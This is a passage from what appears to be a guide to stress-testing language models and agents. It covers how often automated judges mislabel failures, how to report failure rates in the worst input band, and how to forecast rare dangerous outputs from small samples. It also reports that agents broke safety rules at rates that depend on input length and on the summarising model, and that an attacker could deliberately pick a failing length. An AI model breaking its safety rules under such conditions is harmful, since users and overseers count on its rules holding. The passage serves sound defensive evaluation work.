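Scoring errors matter too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) follows a similar plan, with five replies to every prompt, a prediction of which prompts hide more failures, and then many more replies to check it. Its automated judge agreed with people on 80% of the replies, and about a fifth of the failures it flagged weren't failures. Evaluators should therefore read the replies marked as failures in the suspected band before drawing conclusions from it.

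The published result should include the failure rate in the worst band as well as the average. The second agent's average failure rate across the cells is 6.4%, but its rate in the worst band is 25%. Readers also need the band's limits, the retest result with its margin of error, the number of bands the tester searched, and an estimate of how often real inputs fall in the band.

### Forecast failures that are too rare to appear

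Two thousand tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, but a widely used model would produce it every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate such risks from a small sample. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses might have a p of 0.001, which a tester can estimate from many replies or sometimes calculate from the model's token probabilities.

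The forecast uses only the riskiest requests in the sample. The researchers convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. They then extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a p of 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 a p of 0.001. The power of ten has gone from −4 to −3, so it has shrunk by a quarter. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase:

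| Requests | Power of ten | p of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 0.05 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

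A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used 309 requests, each worded 25 ways. Estimates from 30% of these prompts reliably predicted the worst-case risk among the rest. This test was easier than forecasting for entirely new requests if different wordings of the same request ended up in both groups.

The forecasting method assumes that the sample resembles real use, which can fail when a valley is narrow. If 0.1% of real prompts fall in the valley, a sample of 1,000 contains about one of them, and the forecast line mostly reflects prompts from outside it. A sample of only short prompts contains none if the valley occurs at longer lengths. A tester who suspects a valley in some range of inputs should make a separate forecast from requests in that range.

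### Cost, rarity and moving boundaries

The plan is fairly cheap for single prompts. The broad pass uses around 29 million tokens, an average of about 26,000 per prompt. Agents cost more because they take many steps. The 2,225 runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500, so 2,000 similar runs would cost roughly $2,250. The longest tasks would cost more per run. Some of the tasks Salle and colleagues used allowed ten hours on a specialised chip, and they ran each setup only twice per task. With so few runs, testers can't cover a range of lengths and should concentrate on the known switches.

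A harder objection is that length is only one of many variables. Hadeliya and colleagues found that models' behavior also changed with the kind of padding and with whether it came before or after the task. Testers can choose both at random for each test without running more tests, but they will probably still miss a valley that appears only under several unusual conditions at once, unless they can use a known switch to work out which combination to try.

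A narrow band where the model fails can matter even if few real prompts fall in it. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day to which a safety rule applies, and 2% fall in a band where the model breaks the rule 25% of the time. That is 50 failures a day. If the band is a range of document lengths, people who always work with documents of that length will face these failures repeatedly, and anyone who wants the model to fail can choose that length on purpose. It makes sense to fix the most common bands first, but the results should still include the rare ones.

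Finally, the lengths at which a model fails can change with a new version or when the software around it changes. When Chen let one model write the summaries and another act on them, agents broke the rules 7–13% of the time with GLM-5.1's summaries and 33–93% of the time with DeepSeek's. A developer who replaces only the summarising model could therefore make an agent much less safe without changing the agent itself. A list of bad lengths soon goes out of date, but testers can reuse the code that generates the tests to rerun the broad pass for each version and recheck the old bands. Developers can help by publishing where their systems switch between methods.
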